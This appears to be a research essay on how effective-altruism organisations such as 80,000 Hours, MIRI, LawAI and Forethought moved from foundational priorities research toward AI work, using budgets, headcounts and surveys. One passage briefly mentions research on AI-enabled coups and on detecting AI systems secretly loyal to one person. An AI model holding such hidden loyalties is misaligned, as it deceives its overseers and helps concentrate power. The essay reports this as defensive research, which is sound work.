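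New work can qualify without being about AI. Staff ask how much a project would help AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics can qualify if AI makes them more likely. A study of population ethics might also qualify if someone could show which decision about AI it would change, but foundational researchers can rarely show that in advance.

80,000 Hours called the decision a values-driven response to a changing world, and its later statements support this. Its May 2026 strategy still lists impartial concern for all beings, the importance of future generations and caution about moral uncertainty among its basic assumptions (80,000 Hours, 2026). Foundational researchers developed much of the case for these ideas, and GPI's philosophers were still arguing about several of them when the institute closed. 80,000 Hours still relies on that work, though it now does much less to send people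 into it.

### How much of this was new

80,000 Hours had already ranked AI first in 2016. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, under its baseline assumptions that year, 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in poor countries, its lowest-rated area.

Until 2025, however, much of its output didn't reflect that ranking. Only about 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes released in 2024 were about AI, which staff decided was too few for an issue they considered so urgent. The advisers had less to change, because they already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. By mid-2025 they had also raised their standard for accepting applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20 per cent. They had begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The job board's staff were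 spending less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. They relied more on outside evaluators in those fields and accepted that they might miss jobs at less established organisations.

Some of this began well before the announcement. 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in January 2021 because advising looked more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because its staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made quick results more valuable.

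80,000 Hours was also growing, from the equivalent of about 24 full-time staff in 2022 to 37 in 2024. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports 50, on a slightly different count. The organization could probably have kept one or two people researching other careers without shrinking its AI work, but it chose not to, saying it did not yet have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well.

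### What happened to its advice on foundational research

In 2016, 80,000 Hours put prioritisation research in its top category, alongside AI risk and promoting effective altruism. Its *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* later named global priorities researcher as one of ten priority paths. As recently as October 2024, *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* listed a new article on global priorities research among those 80,000 Hours was writing or considering.

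Eight months later, 80,000 Hours took the subject off its list of problems. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) gives clarity and simplicity as the reason. Research into which problems matter most is awkward to rank alongside problems such as nuclear war or factory farming. 80,000 Hours also removed two similar entries, on building effective altruism and improving how institutions make decisions, but said it still thought all three very important. This explanation is plausible. The three subjects do belong together, and 80,000 Hours itself does the kind of work it was taking off the list, since it helps other people work on pressing problems. But it had put up with the same difficulty for years.

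A student can learn more about current priorities from 80,000 Hours' career page on this kind of research, *Research into global priorities*. The page still recommends the path and says that such research has changed 80,000 Hours' own view of which problems come first. A note at the top warns that the page is out of date because some of the organisations have closed, but the text still describes GPI as one of the top places to work and invites readers to look at its vacancies. It also calls Coefficient Giving the leading organisation for applied research of this kind, although that funder has closed one of its research teams and lost the other. The funder took that name in November 2025, so somebody edited the page more than three months after GPI closed, perhaps only to replace the old name.

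The note links to a newer review of careers in macrostrategy, which 80,000 Hours describes as more narrowly focused on big-picture questions about the future in light of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours therefore still recommends thinking about the long-term future, provided that the work considers AI. In June 2025, it also gave more prominence in its problem list to the moral status of digital minds, a subject as philosophical as anything GPI studied.

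The decision by 80,000 Hours gave lower priority to global health and animal welfare as well as to foundational research and nuclear security, except where they bear on AI. It is therefore weak evidence of how the organization would rank foundational research against, say, malaria prevention.

### A later forecast and the same strategy

Until the end of January 2026, the 80,000 Hours strategy page referred to "AGI by 2030", but it now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds 2030 plausible but now puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before, and gives neither period more than 50 per cent. This is consistent with a wide range of forecasts. Probabilities of 25 per cent before 2030 and 35 per cent from 2030 to 2035 would give a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, while 10 and 20 per cent would give only 30 per cent.

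80,000 Hours kept the same strategy, and by its own reasoning it probably should have. The announcement relied on AGI by 2030 being plausible, not probable, and a delay of a few years leaves more time to influence laws and norms. The 2016 estimates show that a modest change in the forecast could do little to the ranking. If AI work is a thousand times as promising as the lowest-rated area, halving its value still leaves it 500 times as promising. Those numbers are crude, and 80,000 Hours says it does not take such calculations literally, but nobody with roughly those beliefs would change strategy because the forecast moved from 2029 to 2033.

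The short forecast therefore explains why 80,000 Hours concentrated its effort in 2025, while the choice of AI rested on older beliefs about how much is at stake. This makes the strategy more robust than its critics supposed, but also harder to refute. A less flattering explanation is that 80,000 Hours was reluctant to reconsider because it had just hired a video team, rebuilt its website and reorganised its podcast around AI. It had already said that it would set a reasonably high threshold for changing its approach.

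A later date should still make some difference to the kind of work it recommends, because there is more time for a doctorate or for research that takes five years to influence anyone. How much more foundational research is worth in that case depends on models of research timing. The footnote doesn't mention this adjustment.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours ranks misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and biological risks made worse by AI as the most pressing problems by a considerable margin. It expects AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual tasks to exist "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. 80,000 Hours says it chose a conservative date so that the document would not become outdated, and asks readers not to take it as its current forecast, so the date does not necessarily mean another delay.

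Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives more varied advice. In May 2026 Penguin Random House published the new edition of his career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. The 2017 edition reached about 60,000 readers, and according to 80,000 Hours the publisher hopes to reach about 200,000 within two years. 80,000 Hours calls the book a "cause-agnostic introduction" to choosing a career, though in one of its two new chapters on AI, Todd argues that AI is the most pressing issue society faces.

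In an interview with Qureshi, recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd set out three possible timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest. A senior government official has influence now and may lose the chance to use it, but a new graduate with little influence might do more good after some years of training. This advice leaves more room for slow research than the March 2025 announcement did. Todd was still concerned about the near future, and said that forecasters with good records had put a 10 per cent chance on AI beginning to automate AI research in 2026.

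### Objections and replies

Several critics thought 80,000 Hours was throwing away a reputation for neutrality that had taken 13 years to build. Rocky, a commenter on its announcement, argued that it should have kept the name for general advice and launched the AI work as a sister organisation, because no small newcomer could quickly replace the original. Another commenter, Håkon Harnes, asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities.

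Staff replied that a second organisation would take time and effort they could not spare, and that the existing website did not tell readers how urgent they thought AI was. Koehler accepted the risk that Harnes described. If AI progressed slowly, she wrote, 80,000 Hours' reputation might well suffer, which would be worse for its impact "but better for the world". The strongest part of this reply is the point about honesty, because an adviser who believes that one problem is far more pressing than the rest, and plays this down to seem neutral, misleads the people it advises. Organisers of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago had already grown uneasy about sending students to 80,000 Hours for general advice, because they knew how heavily it favoured AI. But 80,000 Hours could have met the demands of honesty by stating its view clearly, without ending its research into other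 careers.

There is more evidence for the worry about recruitment into effective altruism. People have often come to the movement through global health or animal welfare and become interested in AI later. A co-founder of Mieux Donner, a French group that promotes effective giving, wrote that he had found effective altruism while looking for ways to do good in his career, and would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest share of his donations the previous year had gone to AI. If many people follow that route, a narrower website could eventually leave AI safety with fewer supporters. Another critic, who works on AI full time, cited survey results in which about 30 per cent of people in the movement said they would not have joined if it had not focused on the cause they cared about most.

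80,000 Hours largely conceded this. Chana Messinger, who runs its video programme, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking. Bowerman answered that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Koehler hoped that urgency would attract new audiences, such as older people whom the earlier message had not reached. Early audience figures are good. The organisation's first long video about AI had 5.1 million views by the mid-2025 review, and total hours of engagement that year were already more than double the 2024 figure. But audience size is a poor measure of what the critics feared losing, and 80,000 Hours admits that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere. A better test would be whether people who join effective altruism after 2025 still name 80,000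 Hours as often as earlier recruits did.

The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than one cause, and smaller services such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers still advise on other fields. These organisations may fill part of the gap, but none is an obvious alternative for a student deciding whether to take a doctorate in population ethics.

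A commenter named untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in writing to return to a broader focus if AI stalled, for example if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models failed a chosen test by 2030. The closest thing to a reply is in the announcement itself, where 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and to revisit its priorities after 2025. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours repeats that it would change course if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it sets no numerical threshold.

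There is a fair case against a fixed trigger for changing strategy, since investment could fall while AI risk grew, and a test chosen in 2025 could be obsolete by 2027. But without one, outsiders can't easily tell a considered decision to continue from a reluctance to admit error. To its credit, 80,000 Hours openly disclosed the later forecast in the January 2026 revision, but nobody outside could say how much later the date would have to be before the strategy changed.

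*80000 Hours pivots to AI*, a post by a self-described young newcomer, accepted that the decision might be justified but objected to the lack of transparency and community input. Messinger said that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year, though she did not mean a formal consultation. An independent charity doesn't owe its readers a consultation, but publishing a draft might have drawn these objections earlier.

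Geoffrey Miller criticized 80,000 Hours from the opposite side. He thought it had done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies in the hope of improving them from within, since the companies had not slowed down. Koehler replied that she was less pessimistic than Miller about how AGI would go, and that working out how to pause AI development would fall within the new strategy. If Miller is right, sending philosophers to AI companies could be worse than leaving them where they were.

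### Evidence that people changed jobs

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board in 2024, and thought the true total could be up to three times as high. According to its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful the board was and learned of about 181 placements it had not known about. Applicants from the board made up around 21 per cent of the best candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. That share is probably too high for the field as a whole, because organisations that hire through the board have more reason to answer the survey.

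The headhunting figures come closer to showing cause and effect. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. It also counted 15 cases in 2025 where it believed the role would otherwise probably have gone unfilled. In each case, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it had not been considering. This is good evidence that the search brought the employer and the hire together, but weaker evidence that the role would have stayed unfilled, because the employer might have found someone else a month later.

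Demand for the headhunting service has since grown. De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, and more than 40 placements since 2025. She also reports that roughly half of the people AI organisations hired for these roles had never been in 80,000 Hours' database of more than 16,000 candidates.

None of these figures shows how many people came from foundational research, and they don't separate newcomers to the field from people moving between AI safety organisations. Even for a direct move from foundational research, the cause would be unclear. If a philosopher's contract ended when GPI closed and they then found an AI policy job on the 80,000 Hours job board, 80,000 Hours would rightly record a placement, but the closure would have been the main cause of the move.

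Messinger gives a rare first-hand account. She wrote that while she was considering a job at 80,000 Hours, she had been excited by its readiness to act on its beliefs about AI. However, she moved from broad community work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, not from foundational research, and she joined the organisation that gives the career advice.

### The size of the AI safety field

In 2022, AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other work.

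Technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold, but the second increase is probably exaggerated. Many of the 45 non-technical organisations in the 2025 count already existed in 2022, and their total staff numbers fit a fairly steady rise since 2010 better than a sudden jump, so some of the growth must come from more thorough counting. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose over the same period, from 45 to more than 300, though adding an interest to a profile is much easier than changing fields.

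The count came from finding organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visiting their websites and estimating how many staff worked on AI safety. It has errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is listed with 25 people, but a member of its staff said perhaps a quarter of them work on transformative AI. The count also misses people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18 instead of the 10 listed, and many academics who study AI safety work outside organisations labelled as AI safety. The total is best treated as the number of people at known AI safety organisations.

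80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, with only tens working on many of the other risks from AI. The organization's 2026 strategy gives a figure of a few thousand for the broader category of people working on making advanced AI go well.

The 2025 lists also show that few people in the field do basic theory. Agent foundations is mostly mathematical research into what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Organisations in that category had about eight active staff, out of roughly 620 in technical work. Another four worked in the category "theoretical AI safety research". The largest categories were miscellaneous technical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Some theory may be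 counted under "miscellaneous", but not enough to raise the total much.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, appears twice in the count because it moved from theory to advocacy. It is listed as an agent foundations group of ten that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group of five that started the same year. FHI is listed as a technical group of ten that closed in 2024, so its closure counts as a loss to AI safety. GPI is on neither list, despite Thornley's work on the shutdown problem.

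Funding grew faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 were nearly five times its AI safety grants in 2022, while the field's headcount rose less than threefold. The two funding figures cover slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to support the funder's complaint that good people are now scarcer than money. A philosopher considering a move in 2025 would have found more money per AI safety worker than three years earlier. In foundational research, one Oxford institute had closed and a second soon would.

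### What people in the movement say they value

About 1,850 people answered a question in the 2024 EA Survey about how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive. AI risks and global health ranked highest, at roughly the same level. About 70 per cent of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority, while 35 per cent called AI a top priority and 30 per cent called global health one. When asked to divide all the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of about 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 37 per cent to helping people in the near term. Most would not have concentrated on AI nearly as much as 80,000 Hours did a year later.

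Support for cause prioritisation research rose between 2018 and 2020 and fell between 2020 and 2024. This is the best evidence in these surveys that the movement came to value something like foundational research less. But support for work on nuclear security, climate change, mental health and other existential risks rose and fell in the same way, and since 2022 only AI and animal welfare have gained support. Respondents seem to have become more selective about most causes, not to have doubted prioritisation research in particular. At least half still wanted every cause on the list to receive significant resources.

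Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose while average agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. AI's growing popularity therefore did not depend on more people becoming longtermists. People who agreed with longtermism tended to rate AI higher, but some respondents presumably supported AI work because they feared for people alive today, a possibility GPI had raised in its own agenda. A donor who thinks this way has less need to resolve the puzzles of population ethics.

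The survey probably missed people who left effective altruism because they disliked its attention to AI, since respondents had to feel involved enough to fill it in. Highly engaged respondents gave about 39 per cent to longtermist causes, compared with 30 per cent among the less engaged, so the people most likely to run organisations are also more favourable to this kind of work. The survey took place before the March 2025 announcement, so its results can't reflect that decision, but they may well reflect eight years of earlier advice from 80,000 Hours.

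Surveys of leaders are much smaller. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, run with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked people attending a single meeting which skills the movement would need soon and how much different kinds of hire were worth. It had 25 respondents, so two people changing their answers would move a result by eight percentage points. A shorter version sent to other organisations drew seven replies, too few to check whether those at the meeting were typical. The people at the meeting also knew one another and worked on similar problems, so their answers are not fully independent.

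Todd drew on other surveys in which 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful what they most lacked. Many said operations, which covers work such as management, accounting and recruitment. He also described large shortages in communications and in policy and government, and thought people could move into such roles within a couple of months. The interview summary also lists lawyers, historians, economists and engineers as specialists the field needs. The list does not include philosophers, although Todd counts AI sentience among the emerging problems.

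These answers depend on who gets asked. An organisation with 20 engineers and no accountant will correctly say that it needs an accountant, but it won't report a shortage of people asking whether its work is the best use of the money, because it has no vacancy for them. FHI and GPI did that sort of research, but a survey of employers conducted after they closed would not include them.

### Where individual researchers went

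Most of the best-documented moves involve people who already worked on AI. Dafoe left FHI's governance programme for DeepMind about four years before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, and the hiring freeze accounts for many of FHI's other departures.

The dates fit better for Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, but all three were already AI strategists. Career advice is also unlikely to have caused their departures. 80,000 Hours lists an interview with Carlsmith among its top recommendations for learning about global priorities research, so he is more likely to have influenced its advice than to have followed it.

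Askell's move from philosophy to machine learning comes closest to showing that a researcher had reassessed the value of foundational research. But Gooen chose her as an example because she had succeeded. Philosophers who tried the same move and failed, or who took ordinary university posts without announcing it, are much harder to find.

A useful study would follow everyone who worked at FHI or GPI in a given year, not just the well-known researchers, and record each person's field before and after, whether their contract was ending, and what other offers they had. A researcher who turned down a secure post in population ethics to join an AI laboratory would be much stronger evidence of a changed judgement than one who took the only job available.

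The advice may matter more for people who have not yet started a research career. Students who would once have read about GPI and applied for a doctorate in economics or philosophy may now take a short course in AI safety instead, and no institute will count them as departures. Economics doctorates often take six years, so a student who chose the course over a doctorate in 2025 would otherwise have been looking for a first research post in about 2031.

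## Foundational research that continued, moved or changed subject

GPI's closure removed an obvious first employer for young philosophers and economists who wanted to study global priorities, but others remain. Foundational research did not shrink nearly everywhere, as would be expected if donors and researchers had simply come to think less of it. Several organisations applied their old methods to AI, and Rethink Priorities is trying to expand its work comparing causes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on AI from the start, is the clearest case of an organisation abandoning foundational research.

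### MIRI gives up most of its research

MIRI has changed strategy many times. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a kind of mathematical research, and in 2017 it began a programme closer to engineering. By December 2020 its leaders thought this programme had largely failed and were still looking for another plan.

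In 2024, MIRI announced a plan that put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long period. They were more hopeful largely because politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where guests were first asked for their probability of doom.

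He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. For example, if policy work had a 2 per cent chance of averting disaster and research had 1 per cent, MIRI could sensibly move its staff to policy while expecting both to fail.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, doubted that such work would produce "significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's research. Its senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. A commenter who evidently spoke for MIRI later wrote that the leadership did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he thought the world was better for having it.

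MIRI's decision is much better evidence of what its leaders believed about the research than either of the Oxford closures, because MIRI had money and no host university had frozen its hiring. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, though it said it did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for policy work.

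MIRI's new focus on AI policy was evidently not enough by itself to raise the money it wanted. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million in donations (MIRI, 2025) and another $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total of $3.4 million was 57 per cent of the target, in a year when Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled.

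MIRI's change of focus is hard to see from its name or total budget. According to MIRI (2025), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, with roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of the governance team's work, and MIRI describes its remaining alignment research as a small amount.

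Short timelines explain part of the decision. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years. But Yudkowsky and Soares also believed that people should not attempt alignment with their current mental abilities. They would prefer to halt AI, find a way to make some people much more intelligent, and leave alignment to those people. So even an extra 20 years might not have restored their interest in funding agent foundations in 2024.

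One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply. A commenter on the team's departure argued that if the purpose of halting AI is partly to gain time to solve alignment, somebody should keep the relevant research alive until the halt begins. A team that disperses may take years to reassemble. MIRI replied that it remained open to research that would pay off only after a halt, but did not have enough hope in this particular kind.

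Some researchers continued. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured a grant, but was getting back to his research anyway. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the team's removal, but after talking to its members he decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, and began helping them find a legal sponsor. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired two people for mathematical AI safety while MIRI was moving away from that work. Even so, only about eight people were active in agent foundations, according to the 2025 headcount.

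A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity during the 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. MIRI's leaders could agree with this and still expect more from another year of talking to governments than from another year of agent foundations research.

### From legal priorities to AI law

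The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began as the Legal Priorities Project, which researchers at Harvard founded after meeting through an effective altruism group at the law school. According to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, the project started in 2020 and aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. Its first task was to identify the legal questions that most deserved study, which made it a kind of global priorities research for lawyers.

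LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that the organisation's founders looked at subjects from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it. LawAI now works only on AI. One team advises on American law and policy and another on the European Union's AI Act.

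A third team, Legal Frontiers, does what LawAI calls foundational research. One of its ideas is law-following AI, which means AI systems designed to obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise. This research is more basic than commenting on a draft regulation, but much narrower than asking what lawyers owe to people who will live in a thousand years. LawAI also tells its staff that the goal is to make recommendations someone can act on, not to be interesting or erudite.

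LawAI explains that it judged AI to matter more than the alternatives. It does not say that its earlier research was poor, and without that research the founders would have had less reason to choose AI. But an organisation that has answered its founding question may stop checking the answer. If pandemics came to look more urgent than AI, a group with American and European AI teams would find it awkward to say so.

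### Forethought after global priorities research

William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018. EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* describes it as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a close partner of GPI. The foundation supported academics through fellowships and similar programmes, and Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records a £278,488 grant to promote academic research on global priorities. The foundation shut down in 2024.

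Its successor, called simply Forethought, grew out of the old foundation's legal and administrative structure. MacAskill set it up with Max Dalton, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and Tom Davidson, one of the strategists who left Coefficient Giving. They regard it as a new project with a new team. According to the EA Forum, it launched publicly on 11 March 2025. It employs its own researchers to study how society should handle a transition to AI systems far more capable than people, whereas the old foundation supported academics in many fields.

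Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a basic 2026 budget of $4.1 million, with about 13 full-time staff, and a larger one of $5.1 million, with about 16. Open Philanthropy gave GPI an average of about $2.4 million a year. GPI had other donors, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but Forethought is clearly a substantial organization. With the larger budget, it would have about as many staff as GPI had full-time researchers.

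Some of Forethought's subjects would have been unfamiliar at GPI. Its best-known work concerns AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power because AI systems can do the jobs of soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. This work is fairly close to AI policy, since Forethought advises companies on how to prevent such coups and wants engineers to develop ways to detect AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person.

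Other subjects are plainly foundational. The series *Better Futures* argues that people concerned with the long term have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 units, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is worth 10. The expected value is 8 units. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10, while doubling the value of the average surviving future would raise it to 16. The argument depends on what makes a future good and whether anyone can influence it, questions that would have been familiar to GPI's philosophers. Forethought planned to continue in 2026 by studying whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future and how much moral diversity matters.

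Forethought's *Donate* names FHI, GPI and Open Philanthropy's former Worldview Investigations team as inspirations that no longer exist. It argues that early research on neglected subjects has a surprisingly strong record, since a few people's work on existential risk helped to start today's AI safety field. It adds that new ideas may now spread faster because people in government and AI companies are already listening. This record is selective because it omits early research that led nowhere. Better evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which has stopped researching most careers outside AI but told Forethought that Forethought's macrostrategy papers were among the main influences on its new problem ranking.

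Forethought also reports that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving both evaluated it and now recommend it to other donors. Coefficient Giving had by then lost its own team for this kind of research. Its recommendation fits the view, which its chief executive's letter suggests, that such researchers can do better outside a grantmaker. Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, calls Forethought the best institution in the world for macrostrategy. Donation pages quote only favourable opinions, but Carlsmith knows the work of Coefficient Giving's former team from the inside.

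### Researchers and questions that moved elsewhere

Nick Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which continues FHI's central subject outside Oxford. His work there shows that he thinks the questions still deserve his time. Little about the initiative's staff or budget is public, so it isn't evidence that donors would fund a group close to FHI's size of 40 people.

Research from GPI is harder to trace because much of it was never confined to Oxford. Rethink Priorities counted 16 full-time researchers and 19 affiliates or scholars at GPI in early 2025. The affiliates kept their university salaries when GPI closed, and could keep working on population ethics or the economics of growth if their departments allowed it. Most of GPI's own staff needed new jobs. Those who find academic posts will also have to teach, and will choose subjects partly to please colleagues and journal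 editors who have no interest in how philanthropists should spend additional money. The same research can continue under those conditions, but on a smaller scale.

The study of digital minds has probably gained most from the turn to AI. FHI and GPI both worked on it, and Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, describes several newer projects at the organisation. Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires, so an AI system may be a candidate for consciousness under some theories but not others. Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model assesses a system's traits under many such theories and combines the results. New York University's Center for Minds, Ethics, and Policy held a workshop on the model with people from leading AI companies. Rethink Priorities has also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050, and is seeking $130,000 to study whether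 they should have rights like people, protections like animals, or some new legal status.

Twenty years ago, research on whether AI systems matter morally would have been a philosophical curiosity. It now has an obvious audience in AI companies, which must decide how to treat the systems they build. The basic question of which beings matter morally has not changed, but AI has made donors more willing to fund research on it.

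The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, also narrowed its agenda. It now focuses on the personas that AI models adopt and on safe Pareto improvements, an idea from game theory for changing how agents bargain so that none ends up worse off. The work on safe Pareto improvements is as abstract as most of GPI's work, but the agents are AI systems.

Rethink Priorities is the largest organisation in this section that never stopped comparing causes. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018, and it researches global health, animal welfare, AI and general questions of method. Its core budget for 2026, assuming no growth, is $7.5 million, and Davis thought it could use at least $9.3 million. The Worldview Investigations team, where the philosophers work, spent only about $825,000 in 2025, or 14 per cent of the organisation's estimated expenses.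 Rethink Priorities is also adding an AI strategy team, though Davis's estimate for 2025 put that team's spending at just $25,000.

| Case | What it did before | What it does now | Latest size or budget | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Bostrom's research at FHI | Macrostrategy | No public figure | Same questions in a new place |
| GPI's researchers and affiliates | Global priorities research | Research at other universities, where posts allow | 16 researchers and 19 affiliates or scholars before the closure | Same questions in a new place, probably on a smaller scale |
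| Rethink Priorities | Research within and across causes | The same, with more on AI | $7.5 million core budget for 2026 | Same questions in the same place |
| Digital minds | Philosophy of mind and moral status | The same, applied to AI systems | Spread across several groups | Same methods applied to AI |
| Forethought | Support for academic global priorities research | AI macrostrategy | $4.1 million basic budget for 2026 | Same methods applied to AI |
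| LawAI | Finding the most important legal questions | AI law and policy | No public figure | Same methods applied to AI, mostly for immediate use |
| MIRI | Mathematical and technical alignment research | Communication and governance | About $8 million projected for 2026 | Abandonment of most of its research |

GovAI, which left FHI in 2021, would belong in the same group as LawAI. The groups are rough, since Forethought gives companies some advice and MIRI still does some alignment research.

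Only MIRI and LawAI state outright that they changed subject because their view of the value of research had changed. MIRI's leaders came to think their own research was less valuable, mainly because they expected it to come too late. LawAI's founders came to see AI as a more important subject, but did not claim that other legal research had become worthless. MIRI's statement is more credible because it reflects badly on years of its own work, whereas LawAI's makes its present work sound important.

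Forethought and Rethink Priorities say the opposite, that foundational questions are neglected and deserve more money. Both were asking for donations at the time, so their opinion alone is weak evidence. Coefficient Giving's recommendation of Forethought is stronger evidence because Coefficient Giving did not stand to gain from it.

### A shortage older than the turn to AI

In 2025 Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team also estimated how much staff time ten organisations connected with effective altruism spent on different kinds of prioritisation. It estimated that 89 per cent of this time went to ranking interventions within a single cause, 9 per cent to ranking whole causes and only 2 per cent to comparing interventions across causes.

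Those shares include GPI, which was still open at the time. The team estimated that GPI supplied nearly 16 of the roughly 20 full-time-equivalent staff who ranked whole causes. Without GPI, and with the other figures unchanged, about four remain, and work within single causes rises from 89 to 96 per cent of the total. Direct comparison across causes falls only from about four full-time equivalents to three, all at Rethink Priorities.

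When the career adviser 80,000 Hours turned to AGI, it lost about four full-time equivalents of work comparing different causes, about a quarter of what the GPI closure removed. Before the change, it had about five full-time equivalents doing prioritisation, of whom three ranked causes and one compared interventions across them. Afterwards, the team counted all five as working within a single cause.

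These numbers are rough. GPI rarely compared named causes, so assigning nearly 16 of its full-time equivalents to that task was generous. The team also counted all 32 of GovAI's full-time equivalent researchers as working on prioritisation within AI, although much AI policy research does not rank anything. Leaving GovAI out would lower the single-cause share by only about two percentage points, so the imbalance would remain.

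The team gave several explanations for the imbalance. Researchers who stay within one field can use a common measure, such as years of healthy life, and build on an existing literature. Funders and institutions are already organised by cause, and a specialist has less reason to ask whether the whole field deserves its money. But the best project in a lower-ranked cause may do more good than an average project in the top one, and people who work on only one cause won't find this out.

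Comparison across causes is also much less certain. If two campaigns cost the same and one improves the lives of 1,000 hens while the other improves the lives of 500, the first is twice as good however much a hen's welfare matters. But that weight matters when the first campaign is compared with a health programme worth 50 units of human welfare. If each hen counts for 0.01 of a unit, the campaign is worth 10 units, less than the health programme, but if each counts for 0.9, it is worth 900, far more. One commenter on the count saw this as the main weakness of cross-cause research. The team replied that a donor who refuses to make the comparison is still uncertain and still has to choose, which seems right. The extra uncertainty makes the research harder to do well but also more valuable.

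Another objection is that AI work may span several causes. MacAskill has suggested treating AI safety, the character of AI systems, digital minds and AI-enabled coups as separate causes. Forethought would then be comparing causes whenever it chose among them, and much of the work that seems to have disappeared would have moved inside AI. The team accepted that its categories were not clearly separated, but pointed out that a movement which compared only vertebrates with invertebrates would have stopped looking for the best cause overall. The same is true of a movement that compares only kinds of AI work.

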